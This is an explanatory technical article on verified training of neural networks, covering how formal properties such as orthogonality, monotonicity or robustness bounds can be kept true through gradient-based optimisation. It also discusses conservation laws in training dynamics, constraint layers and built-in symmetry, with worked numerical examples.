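# Verified training of neural networks: can a formal property be kept true throughout optimisation?

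## What it means to keep a property true during training

Verified training is the study of how to change a neural network's weights while keeping an exactly stated property true. It combines the training procedures of machine learning with the guarantees of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Most work on verifying neural networks starts from a finished network, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) lists the lack of emphasis on training algorithms among the field's open issues. This gap matters because a proof about a network covers only one setting of its weights. Training replaces that setting many thousands of times, and the proof may not hold for the new weights.

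### Training as a loop

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers (the pixels of an image, say) and returns another list (a score for each class the image might belong to). It works in layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a simple fixed function to each entry, most often ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of the matrices and constant vectors are the weights, or parameters, and θ stands for all of them together. A loss function measures how bad the network's outputs are on the training data. Its gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight rises, so a small move against the gradient lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats one line:

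θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of the data, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent (SGD). An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into new weights. SGD is the simplest, and others, such as Adam, also use earlier gradients.

Training is a loop in the programmer's sense, and program verification has used loop invariants to reason about loops since the work of Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare in the late 1960s. *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) defines a loop invariant as a statement about the program's state that passes two tests. Initiation requires the statement to hold once the loop's setup has run. Consecution requires that if it holds before a pass through the loop, it also holds after that pass. Together they show that it holds after any number of passes. For example, Euclid's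 algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two positive integers by repeatedly replacing the larger number with the difference of the two. The numbers shrink but their greatest common divisor stays the same, so when the two numbers are equal, each of them is the answer.

Training is a loop whose state is the weights θ. The setup chooses the starting weights, and each pass makes one update. An invariant of training is therefore a statement that is true of the starting weights and remains true after every update. An invariant such as "every weight lies between −1 and 1" can hold even while every weight changes.

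A property can stay true throughout a loop and still fail consecution. Furia and Meyer (2009), in *Inferring Loop Invariants using Postconditions*, give a loop that sets x to 1 and then flips its sign on every pass. The statement x ≥ −1 is always true in this loop, but it fails consecution because x = 5, which the loop never reaches, also satisfies it, and a pass would turn 5 into −5. The stronger statement −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 passes consecution and implies the original. Similarly, a network can keep a property throughout training even when proving this step by step requires a stronger statement.

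### At the end, after every update, or in every run

People who speak of training with guarantees may mean any of three things.

The weakest requirement is that the property hold when training ends. Certified training, a family of methods that build a verifier's calculations into the loss, aims for this. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, describe the resulting networks as more likely to satisfy a requirement and easier to verify, so the trained network still has to be checked. Meeting the requirement only at the end may be enough for a network that nobody uses before then.

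Keeping a property true after every update matters when the network is in use while it learns, or when someone may stop training at any point and deploy the current weights. In *Towards a study of performance for safe neural network training*, Kheterpal and Jeannin worry that requiring safety at each step may confine the search to a small part of the weight space, because unconstrained training can cross unsafe regions on its way to good weights. They propose to measure this effect on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Engineers have compressed its lookup table of 120 million states into neural networks. The paper is a plan and contains no results.

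Checking every update of one training run verifies the property only for that run, because another random seed or one altered training example leads to different weights. The most demanding target is therefore a property that holds in every run the algorithm could produce. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) consider a family of datasets, such as all those an attacker could make by altering a limited number of examples. For each weight, they compute an interval that contains every value training could reach on any of those datasets. If a weight is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the possible gradients lie between −1 and 2, the interval after one step is [0.3, 0.6], and the calculation for the next step has to start from that whole interval.

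In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) call an update procedure safe if, for every possible dataset, the updated network's expected score on the chosen property stays at or below a threshold δ, where lower scores are better. The dataset could be empty, so the starting weights must already meet the threshold. A procedure that never changes those weights is then also safe, so the guarantee is of little use without a measurement of how much the network can still learn.

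A proof of initiation and consecution that holds for any batch of data covers every update of every training run. Proving that someone actually trained a network with the stated code and data is a different problem.

### Weights and behaviour

A specification is a precise, checkable statement of the property to be guaranteed. Some specifications concern the weights themselves. For example, one might require a square weight matrix W to be orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by an orthogonal matrix never changes the vector's length. A program can test for orthogonality with one matrix multiplication.

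A behavioural property is a condition on what the network outputs for a stated set of inputs. Singh and colleagues write it as a pair: a precondition that picks out the inputs and a postcondition that the outputs must meet. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the ACAS Xu properties: if the intruding aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards one's own, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". Another example is robustness around an input x̂, which requires every x within distance ε of x̂ to give an output within δ of the output at x̂. Such sets usually contain infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot prove that the property holds. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification. It may return a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". The problem is hard in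 general, even for plain ReLU networks.

A property of a network's weights can hold throughout training while the network's behaviour changes. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models that a developer had released in 4-bit form, with each weight rounded to one of sixteen levels (times a shared scale). They let each weight move only inside its own rounding interval, so that rounding again gives back the released codes. These codes, a property of the weights, stayed the same, but the models could now answer questions they had failed before, as intended. Liu and colleagues accordingly do not claim that tests of the released model carry over to the updated one. Behaviour can also stay the same while the weights change. In a ReLU network, doubling every weight leading into a hidden unit, along with the unit's bias, and halving every weight leading out leaves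 every output unchanged.

### A rotation that drifts

Suppose a 2×2 weight matrix W starts at the identity and must stay orthogonal. In place of a gradient step, each update multiplies W by I + 0.1J, where J is the quarter-turn rotation with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The multiplier therefore has rows (1, −0.1) and (0.1, 1). The update starts in the direction of a rotation but follows a straight line, while the set of rotations is curved, so W does not stay orthogonal.

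Since Jᵀ = −J and JᵀJ = I, the effect on lengths is easy to work out:

(I + 0.1J)ᵀ(I + 0.1J) = I + 0.1(J + Jᵀ) + 0.01 JᵀJ = 1.01 I

Every step multiplies squared lengths by 1.01. After 100 steps they have been multiplied by 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70, so lengths have grown by a factor of about 1.64. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) sets the same calculation as an exercise about an oscillating spring, where squared length corresponds to energy and a step of size h multiplies it by 1 + h². The physics text *High precision applications of lattice gauge theories* (2017) points out that the error has no upper limit. Smaller steps reduce the growth but don't eliminate it. With h = 0.01, it takes 1,000 steps to cover the same total angle, and lengths still grow by 5%.

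Relaxing the requirement does not make it an invariant either. Suppose lengths only have to stay within 5% of 1. They do at the start and after each of the first nine updates, but not after the tenth, so a check that stopped after nine updates would have found no violation.

Multiplying by the matrix exponential exp(0.1J) instead rotates the vector by 0.1 radians. This matrix has rows (cos 0.1, −sin 0.1) and (sin 0.1, cos 0.1), and in real-number arithmetic it preserves length exactly after any number of steps. Computers round, however, and Cordeiro and colleagues count the mismatch between real-number proofs and floating-point programs among the field's unsolved problems.

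Methods for keeping a property true rest on four basic devices, and all of them can be tried on this example.

A property holds by construction if it holds for every possible setting of the trainable parameters. For example, a network can keep a weight matrix W orthogonal by computing it as W = exp(A − Aᵀ), where A is an unconstrained matrix that the optimiser changes. In the 2×2 case, A − Aᵀ has zeros on the diagonal and −a and a off it, so W is the rotation by the angle a, whatever A contains. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes this method for matrices of any size, as the software library GeoTorch implements it. Liu and colleagues use the same approach to keep weights within their rounding intervals. Each weight is its released value plus a fixed margin times tanh of a trainable quantity. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, no learning rate or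 sequence of gradients can push the weight out of its interval.

Projection makes the usual update, even if it breaks the property, and then moves the weights to the nearest point of the allowed set. In the example, this means dividing by √1.01 after each update, which leaves a rotation of 0.0997 radians instead of 0.1. Optimisers for orthogonal matrices do something similar with whole layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use projection to maintain a behavioural requirement. They first compute a region of weights where the requirement provably holds, then project each proposed update onto it. The nearest allowed point may still give a poor model. When Liu and colleagues took a training run that had already diverged and projected it back into the rounding intervals, every weight was allowed but the model was useless, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 2.1 million.

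A penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the violation, here λ times the sum of squared entries of WᵀW − I. If squared lengths have reached 1 + e, the penalty's part of the step shrinks W by the fraction ce, where c = 4ηλ. The outward drift and inward pull balance when (1 − ce)² + 0.01 = 1, so ce is about 0.005. Lengths settle 2.5% too long with c = 0.1 and 0.5% too long with c = 0.5. They never settle at 1, and beyond c = 1 the correction overshoots and lengths oscillate. Real networks show a related trade-off. *Distributed Retraction-Free and Communication-Efficient Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold* (2025) reports tests of an orthogonality penalty on two standard image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-18, using the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. At λ = 10, accuracy was fairly high but the matrices were only loosely orthogonal. Raising λ to 1,000 brought them closer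 to orthogonal, but accuracy fell sharply.

Rechecking tests the property after each step and rejects the update if the test fails. In the rotation example, a test for exact orthogonality rejects every update, because even the smallest straight step fails. With the 5% tolerance, nine steps pass and then training stalls. Kheterpal and Jeannin suggest a looser version with an "exploration budget", which lets the network violate the property for a set number of iterations. If the network is still unsafe after that, training restarts from the last safe weights. This version no longer guarantees that the property holds after every update. For a behavioural property, each recheck is a call to a verifier, so the method depends on how fast the verifier is and how often it returns "unknown".

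### Bounds on what a network can output

Orthogonality matters here because it is a property of the weights that constrains how the network behaves. A Lipschitz bound for a network f is a number K such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all x and y, so the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. An orthogonal matrix has K = 1, and so does ReLU. The bounds of successive layers multiply, so a stack of orthogonal layers with ReLU between them also has K = 1. The drifted matrix above has K ≈ 1.64, and the product of the bounds for ten such layers is about 145.

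A small K makes it possible to prove that small perturbations cannot change a network's classification. A perturbation of length r changes the difference between two scores by at most √2·K·r. If the correct class outscores every other class by at least m, the answer therefore cannot change while r is below m/(√2·K). For m = 0.5, this radius is about 0.35 when K = 1 and about 0.22 when K = 1.64. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the answer. It depends on the proof method as well as the network, and it can be lower than the true share of inputs on which the network is correct and robust, but never higher.

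When no Lipschitz bound is available, or the available one is too large, a verifier can compute a range that is guaranteed to contain the true value but may be wider than necessary. Such a range is called a sound bound. Interval bound propagation (IBP) finds one by passing intervals instead of numbers through the layers. It adds two intervals by adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends, and it applies ReLU to an interval by applying it to both ends. If x₁ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ in [2, 3], then 2x₁ + x₂ lies in [2, 5], and ReLU leaves that interval unchanged. IBP takes little more computation than running the network twice.

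IBP's weakness is that it ignores relations between quantities. Suppose a network computes x − x for x in [−1, 1]. The output is always 0, but IBP bounds x and −x separately by [−1, 1], adds the two intervals and returns [−2, 2]. (Albarghouthi works the same example on [0, 1].) This bound is sound because it contains 0, but it is too loose to prove even that the output stays below 1. Such imprecision can build up from layer to layer.

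During training, this means that a property can hold after an update even though the verifier can't prove it, so a method that rechecks with IBP will reject some harmless updates. Certified training instead trains the network to be easier to verify. Albarghouthi describes how SGD can minimise IBP's upper bound on the loss over all small perturbations of each training input, which steers the weights towards values that make the bound tight enough to be useful. Singh and colleagues warn that training with an imprecise verifier can constrain the network too heavily and greatly reduce its ordinary accuracy, while a precise verifier often makes the optimisation too complicated to solve well.

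## Quantities that ordinary gradient descent conserves

Ordinary training has some invariants that follow from the network's architecture and hold for any training data, whereas orthogonal matrices and rounding intervals are properties that a designer chooses and has to protect. Strictly speaking, most of these invariants belong to gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent in which the steps become infinitely small and the weights follow a smooth path with velocity dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). A conservation law is a function of the weights that stays constant along every such path, for every dataset and starting point. Real training takes finite steps, so most of the laws hold only approximately.

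### From symmetry to conservation

The doubling and halving of weights around a ReLU unit, which leaves every output unchanged, works with any positive factor α in place of 2. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive conservation laws from symmetries of this kind. Write w for the weights into the unit, bias included, and v for the weights out of it. The loss depends only on the outputs, so L(αw, v/α) = L(w, v) for every α > 0. Since the left side does not vary with α, its derivative at α = 1 is zero:

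w·∂L/∂w − v·∂L/∂v = 0

Under gradient flow, ‖w‖² changes at the rate −2w·∂L/∂w and ‖v‖² at the rate −2v·∂L/∂v. The two rates are equal, so ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² never changes. The result resembles Noether's theorem in physics, which derives conserved quantities such as energy and momentum from symmetries.

Kunin and colleagues treat two other symmetries in the same way. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that don't change when the same constant is added to every score. As a result, for each feature that enters the last layer, the sum of its weights over all the classes stays constant during training. Batch normalisation rescales a unit's input to a fixed mean and variance, so multiplying the weights just before it by a positive number doesn't change the output, and the squared length of those weights also stays constant during training.

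A symmetry yields a conservation law only if the direction in which it moves the weights is the gradient of some function (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026, *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*). In a network without ReLU, stretching and rotating the hidden layer both leave the outputs unchanged, but only stretching meets this condition.

For a whole layer, the result is called balancedness. Let W₁, W₂ and so on be the weight matrices, ordered from input to output. In a linear network (one without ReLU), the matrix Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ − WₗWₗᵀ stays constant. In a ReLU network, only its diagonal stays constant, and each diagonal entry is one hidden unit's outgoing squared length minus its incoming squared length. Summing the diagonal shows that the difference in total squared size between neighbouring layers is also constant. The layers are balanced when this difference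 is zero. If they start balanced, neither can grow while the other stays small.

### Two weights

The smallest network with such a law has two weights and computes f(x) = abx. Suppose it should learn f(x) = x, with loss ½(ab − 1)², and write r for the error ab − 1. The gradient is (rb, ra). Under gradient flow a² and b² both change at the rate −2rab, so a² − b² stays constant. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works out what a finite step does instead:

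(a − ηrb)² − (b − ηra)² = (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²)

The terms in η cancel and those in η² remain, as they did for the drifting rotation.

If a = 2, b = 0.1 and η = 0.1, then r = −0.8, and one step moves the weights to 2.008 and 0.26. The conserved quantity falls from 3.99 to 3.99 × 0.9936, or about 3.964. Further steps change it less because r shrinks. It ends near 3.951, a total drop of about 1%. With η = 0.01, the total drop is about 0.08%.

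In the language of loop invariants, a² − b² = 3.99 fails consecution for any finite step that starts with a nonzero error. The weaker statement |a² − b²| ≤ 3.99 passes as long as |ηr| is at most √2, because the factor multiplying a² − b² then lies between −1 and 1. In the special case of a balanced start, where a = b, the two weights receive identical updates and remain equal for any step size.

### A complete list for shallow networks

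*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) proved that two-layer networks have no conservation laws beyond those already known. A function of the weights stays constant for every dataset exactly when its gradient is perpendicular to every loss gradient that some dataset could produce, so the more directions in which data can push the weights, the fewer laws there can be.

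A conserved quantity must also stay constant along directions produced by combining gradient fields. Following one field, then another, then retracing each in turn can move the weights in a direction that neither field contains, much as a driver shifts a car sideways into a parking space by combining turns with forward and backward moves. The Lie algebra generated by the gradient fields contains all these directions. If the network has D weights and the directions in this algebra span k dimensions throughout a neighbourhood, there are exactly D − k independent conservation laws there.

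For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, k is smaller than D by the number of hidden units. Each unit conserves its own ‖w‖² − ‖v‖², and there are no other independent laws. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs therefore has 79,400 weights and 100 laws. The proof excludes degenerate cases, such as two hidden units that switch on along the same boundary. The matrix law for two-layer linear networks is also complete outside degenerate cases. For deeper networks, the paper's numerical searches found no additional laws, but there was still no proof that none exist.

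*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extends the list of conserved quantities to the parts of modern networks. A residual network (ResNet) adds each block's input back to its output. This addition contains no weights, so it doesn't change any derivative with respect to the weights, and the block keeps the same conservation laws. In a block of two convolutional layers, each hidden channel has one conserved quantity, which is the squared size of its outgoing filters minus that of its incoming filters.

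An attention layer, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in a text, has four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O. The layer's output depends on them only through the products QᵀK and VᵀO, so each pair acts like two adjacent linear layers. The conserved quantities are QQᵀ − KKᵀ and VVᵀ − OOᵀ. Marcotte and colleagues proved that this list is complete for a layer with a single attention head. With several heads, these two quantities are conserved for each head separately, but whether there are others is an open question.

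Stacking blocks does not create new conservation laws within a block, and the last layer of one residual block and the first layer of the next share none. A law could still combine the weights of several whole blocks. The numerical search found no such law in a two-block ResNet with inputs of more than one dimension, but a one-dimensional example had three laws, one more than its individual blocks account for. The analysis also omits the normalisation layers that transformers normally contain.

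### What real optimisers do to the laws

Training on random batches does not by itself break a law. The symmetry holds for any data, so each batch's gradient is perpendicular to the law's gradient, just like the full one. The error comes from the length of the step. Marcotte and colleagues use this to bound the expected drift of a law h after k steps of SGD with step sizes τ₀, τ₁ and so on:

E|h(θₖ) − h(θ₀)| ≤ ½ C_h C_L (τ₀² + τ₁² + … + τₖ₋₁²)

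Here C_h bounds the curvature of h, and C_L bounds the average squared length of the gradient. For the first step of the two-weight example, the bound is 0.0257 and the actual change is 0.0255. With a constant step size, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the step size shrinks like 1/k, the bound stays finite however long training lasts. The weak point is C_L, because a deep network's gradients are not, in general, guaranteed to stay bounded.

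Marcotte and colleagues checked the scaling on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images and on a transformer that classified film reviews. In both, the drift was proportional to the square of the step size. The ResNet runs lasted only 50 steps, with learning rates between 0.001 and 0.005 and no momentum or weight decay. These results support the formula but give little evidence of how far the quantities move in a full training run.

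One family of conservation laws holds exactly for finite steps. A softmax layer's weight sums over the classes are linear in the weights, so C_h is zero. Every gradient sums to zero over the classes, so subtracting any multiple of it doesn't change the weight sums. In exact arithmetic and without weight decay, SGD therefore conserves these sums at any learning rate. SGD does not conserve the squared length of weights that feed into batch normalisation. The gradient is perpendicular to those weights, so every step with a nonzero gradient increases their squared length by η² times the gradient's squared length.

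Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, makes these otherwise constant quantities change in a known way. If the shrinkage rate is λ, the balancedness differences under gradient flow become e^(−2λt) times their starting values, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, a difference halves in about 35,000 steps. Layers that start balanced stay balanced, as they do without weight decay. Marcotte and colleagues proved that every conservation law with weight decay comes from one without it by undoing the shrinkage.

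Kunin and colleagues tested formulas that combine weight decay with finite steps on VGG-16, which has more than ten million weights. They trained it for 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet with η = 0.1. The predicted curves matched the measured ones almost perfectly. In the version with batch normalisation, the theory covers 12,751 combinations of weights. The curve for the softmax sums can be computed from the starting weights and λ alone. The other formulas need the gradient lengths measured during the run, so they can explain the drift only afterwards.

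Momentum makes each step a running combination of past gradients. If the momentum coefficient β stays fixed while the step size goes to zero, the weights still follow gradient flow, but 1/(1 − β) times as fast, and the conservation laws still hold. At finite step sizes the weights have inertia. Marcotte and colleagues, summarising their 2024 work on momentum, report that the laws then involve time and velocity as well as the weights, and that there are generally fewer of them. In the two-weight network, inertia makes a² − b² drift even along a smooth path, because b picks up speed faster than a. Kunin and colleagues also saw the effects of inertia in VGG-16, where the softmax sums oscillated instead of decaying smoothly when trained with β = 0.99 and weight decay.

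Adam disrupts these conservation laws more. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version that uses the full dataset and switches off Adam's averaging, so every weight moves by the same amount and the sign of its gradient sets the direction. The laws depend on gradient terms cancelling, which they no longer do once their sizes are discarded. For two-layer linear networks and attention layers, they sampled random weights and computed the dimension of the space spanned by the vectors of gradient signs. In every configuration they tested with more than one input, output or hidden unit, these vectors spanned the whole weight space, which rules out a conservation law. These results are numerical and don't prove that the same holds for all sizes.

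The exception is the one-dimensional network, where |a| − |b| is constant. From a = 2 and b = 0.1, sign-based flow raises both weights at the same speed and ends near (2.33, 0.43), whereas gradient flow ends near (2.06, 0.49). Developers mostly train large language models with Adam or its relatives, so the classical laws offer little assurance for those models.

### Large steps

The small-drift picture assumes small steps, but practitioners often use large ones. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ. If λ exceeds 2/η, the distance grows. In experiments that Hofmann cites, full-batch training often drove the largest curvature up to about 2/η, where the weights oscillated while the loss continued to fall over time. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

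In the two-weight network, the curvature at a solution is a² + b². Gradient flow from (2, 0.1) ends at a solution with curvature 4.46. Gradient descent with η = 0.5 cannot settle there because its curvature limit is 4. The error swings from −0.8 to 0.84, then to −0.92 and 0.37, and each step shrinks a² − b². Training settles at a solution with curvature 2.88, where a² − b² is near 2.07, about half its starting value. Because large steps do not conserve a² − b², they have moved the network to a flatter and more balanced solution. Hofmann shows that when the network has to fit a target with several components, a second term appears that can push the weights away from balance.

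Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, gives the general formula for ReLU networks without biases under full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η. Each step changes the difference between two neighbouring layers' squared norms by exactly η² times the difference between their squared gradient norms. The drift over a whole run is harder to predict because the gradients also depend on η. In Medeiros's experiments, the drift grew roughly as η to a power between 1.1 and 1.6.

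One possible explanation is that parts of the network that have finished learning contribute drift proportional to η, while parts still learning contribute drift proportional to η². The per-step identity is proved, but the exponents were fitted to results from small networks that Medeiros trained on a laptop-class processor. The width tests used layers of 16 to 192 units, and with squared-error loss the power law fitted worse as the layers got wider. Extrapolating the power law to large models would therefore be unwise.

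Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis study which conservation laws still hold when the weights oscillate, using the central flow, a smooth path that approximates the average of the oscillating weights. At any instant the oscillation breaks at most one combination of the laws and leaves the others intact, but the broken combination changes over time. When they trained a product of two matrices to match a 3×3 target of rank 2, a model with 12 weights and three laws, no fixed combination stayed conserved throughout the oscillating phase.

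Their largest example was a ReLU network with three hidden units and 15 weights. The formula correctly predicted the drift at a chosen moment. During training, however, the oscillation crossed a ReLU switching point in fewer than ten steps, and the formula's assumptions no longer held.

Gradient descent with finite steps can also have exact invariants. Hofmann considers a single ReLU unit with equal incoming and outgoing weights that learns to output 1. For learning rates up to about 1.598, a unit that starts in a certain range of positive weights stays active after every update. At higher rates, a step can make the incoming weight negative, after which the gradient is zero and the unit stays inactive permanently. This invariant concerns the unit's behaviour, but it covers only one unit on one task.

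### Worth as guarantees

Conservation laws have a basic defect as a way of keeping a specification true, because the designer does not choose them. The architecture and the optimiser determine which quantities stay constant, and the starting weights determine their values. The quantities also carry no direct information about the network's behaviour, since rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit can give ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² any real value without changing any output.

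For two-layer ReLU networks, the completeness proof shows that every conservation law is a function of these differences. Rescaling the weights changes the differences but not the network's behaviour, so the only conserved quantities that depend solely on behaviour are constants, which have the same value for every network. A designer who wants a behavioural property to hold under all training data will therefore have to impose it.

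Conservation laws can still help to prove where training ends up, as the two-weight network shows. Under gradient flow the error obeys dr/dt = −(a² + b²)r. Since a² + b² is at least |a² − b²|, which stays at 3.99, the error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−3.99t), and the network must learn f(x) = x. Training can fail when a² − b² = 0. If it starts with a = −b, the weights move towards (0, 0), where the gradient vanishes and the network outputs zero for every input. Marcotte and colleagues note that balancedness also supports convergence proofs for linear networks, under some assumptions.

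The laws also help to explain which of many solutions training reaches. The network computes 0.2x whether it starts at (a, b) = (2, 0.1) or at a = b ≈ 0.447. Gradient flow takes the first start to (2.06, 0.49) and the second to (1, 1), and the network computes x at both. These two solutions give the same output for every input, but a larger network may have many solutions that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere, so which one training reaches can affect behaviour.

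The starting values can also change the course of learning. In *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, Tanaka and Kunin (2021) trained two copies of VGG11, an image classifier with batch normalisation, from starting weights that differed only in scale. The copies began with the same loss, but their losses then followed different curves. Such effects have led some researchers, as Marcotte and colleagues report, to design training schemes that drive the layers towards balance instead of preserving their initial imbalance, in the hope of faster convergence.

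## Properties guaranteed for any weights, and proven limits on the rest

The most secure way to guarantee a behavioural property is to build it into the network's design, so that no weight update can violate it. Designers know how to do this for only a few kinds of property. For the rest, a verifier has to check the network, and several theorems limit how quickly and precisely it can do so.

### Monotone networks

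Here, a function is monotone if raising an input never lowers the output. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) gives the example of house prices, which typically rise with the size of the house.

Suppose each layer turns its input h into σ(Wh + b), where σ is a non-decreasing function such as ReLU or tanh. The optimiser changes a matrix V of unconstrained numbers, and the network computes each weight as Wᵢⱼ = exp(Vᵢⱼ), as in *MonoNet* (2019), which makes every weight positive. If x ≤ y in every coordinate, then Wx + b ≤ Wy + b, because multiplying by positive numbers and adding preserve the inequality. Applying σ preserves it too, as does each later layer, so increasing an input never decreases an output. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives this proof for weights computed as squares, which are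 never negative.

The proof does not depend on the loss, the data or the optimiser. For example, with a weight of 1, a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 1, an ordinary gradient step would move the weight to −1 and could break monotonicity. With w = exp(v), the same step moves v from 0 to −2 and the weight to about 0.135. However, the gradient for v is w times the gradient for w, so a weight that has become very small recovers slowly.

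The output of such a network is also easy to bound. Over a box of inputs, it is lowest where every input is lowest and highest where every input is highest. IBP computes these two values, so its bounds are exact.

The restriction reduces expressive power. With ReLU and non-negative weights, a network with any number of layers and units can compute only convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between any two of their points. Mikulincer and Reichman use √x on [0, 1] as an example of a function that such networks cannot approximate closely. A convex function within less than 1/8 of √x everywhere would be below 1/8 at x = 0 and below 9/8 at x = 1, so by convexity it would be below ¾ · 1/8 + ¼ · 9/8 = 3/8 at x = ¼. But √¼ is ½, so the error there would exceed 1/8, which is a contradiction.

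Other activations remove this limit. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers can approximate any continuous monotone function if each unit outputs 1 when its input reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent cannot train such units directly, because their slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that four layers also suffice when the activations alternate between ReLU and its mirror image min(0, x). They also propose letting the sign of each weight determine the activation, so that weights need not be made positive with exponentials or squares. For instance, w·ReLU(z) increases with z when w is positive, and w·ReLU(−z) does so when w is negative.

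The network may still need to be very large. For a function of d inputs with Lipschitz bound L, the four-layer construction with threshold units reaches error ε with (d + 2)(L√d/ε)ᵈ units. For L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this means 800 units with two inputs and about 10¹⁶ with ten. This is an upper bound, and many functions need far fewer. But Mikulincer and Reichman also proved that some monotone functions require exponentially many units in a threshold network with non-negative weights, although a network with unrestricted weights can approximate them with polynomially many.

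### Layers that constrain the output

Another approach leaves most of the network unrestricted and corrects its output. Yang, Gu and Yuan (2026), in *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks*, study layers that move a vector to the nearest point satisfying fixed linear equations and inequalities. For example, a network that allocates an investment portfolio might have to output non-negative shares that add up to 1. These layers project outputs instead of weights, and the optimiser cannot undo the projection because it is part of the network.

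One example from Yang and colleagues requires two outputs to satisfy y₁ + y₂ = 1 and y₁ ≥ 0.3. If the preceding layer produces (0.9, 0.5), the projection returns the nearest allowed point, (0.7, 0.3). If it produces (0, 1), the projection returns (0.3, 0.7). Small changes to (0, 1) leave the output at (0.3, 0.7), so the gradient through the projection is zero and this case contributes nothing to training the earlier layers. At the border between the two cases, the projection has no ordinary derivative. Yang and colleagues supply a substitute that takes little computation, and they proved convergence guarantees for Adam when it uses this substitute. The constraint holds whether or not training converges, provided that the program computes the projection accurately.

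An output layer can only enforce conditions on one output at a time. Robustness relates the outputs for two different inputs, so projecting each output separately onto a fixed set doesn't generally guarantee it.

A layer can also guarantee how its output responds to its inputs. Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi (2026), in *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers*, study a layer that divides a limited resource among competing consumers. In their main application, the resource is a protein and the consumers are the genetic target sites that compete for it. The layer finds the free amount f that solves

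M = f + Σⱼ xⱼ f/(Kⱼ + f)

where M is the total resource, xⱼ is the abundance of consumer j, and Kⱼ is a positive number that is larger when the consumer binds the resource more weakly. The right side increases with both f and every xⱼ. If one consumer becomes more abundant, f must therefore fall, and each unit of the other consumers gets less. With M = 1 and a single consumer with x = K = 1, f is about 0.62. Adding an identical consumer lowers f to 0.41, and the fraction of each consumer's sites that are occupied falls from 0.38 to 0.29.

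A small network learns the values Kⱼ, and its last step makes them positive. Khodagholi and colleagues call the certification "training-invariant", meaning that it holds at every step, for any optimiser, loss or dataset. Their proof uses the same argument as for exp(v), since the sign of the response depends only on conditions that every parameter setting meets. Choosing this equation for the layer is an architectural constraint, although they contrast their approach with such constraints.

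The automatic guarantee also covers only a single pool of resource. When several pools interact, the equilibrium must meet a further condition on how the pools affect one another, and positive Kⱼ do not ensure this. The trained example used one pool and 4,739 parameters. It predicted about as well as an ordinary network of the same size, but both were weak, with rank correlations of about 0.11 and 0.10 on held-out data.

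### Built-in symmetry at scale

Guarantees by construction would be of limited use if they limited the performance of large models. The best evidence on this concerns symmetry. A network is equivariant to rotation if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. If the output is a single number, such as a molecule's energy, rotation should not change it. One way to guarantee this for any weights is to give the network only the distances between atoms, which stay the same under rotation.

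Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared an equivariant transformer with a standard one on simulated collisions between rigid objects. They trained both with compute budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, trying several model sizes at each. The equivariant model's loss was about half the standard model's at every budget. When training data were scarce, the standard model could catch up by training on randomly rotated, shifted and reflected copies of the data (data augmentation), but it needed thousands of passes through the data.

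The comparison counts idealised operations, and models with equal counts could differ tenfold in actual training time. The fitted curves give the equivariant model an advantage of about 2.3 times at 10¹⁶ operations and 1.8 times at 10¹⁹. Extending the curves to much larger models, at 10²⁵ operations, would give only 1.2 times, but the exponents are too uncertain to tell whether the advantage is shrinking.

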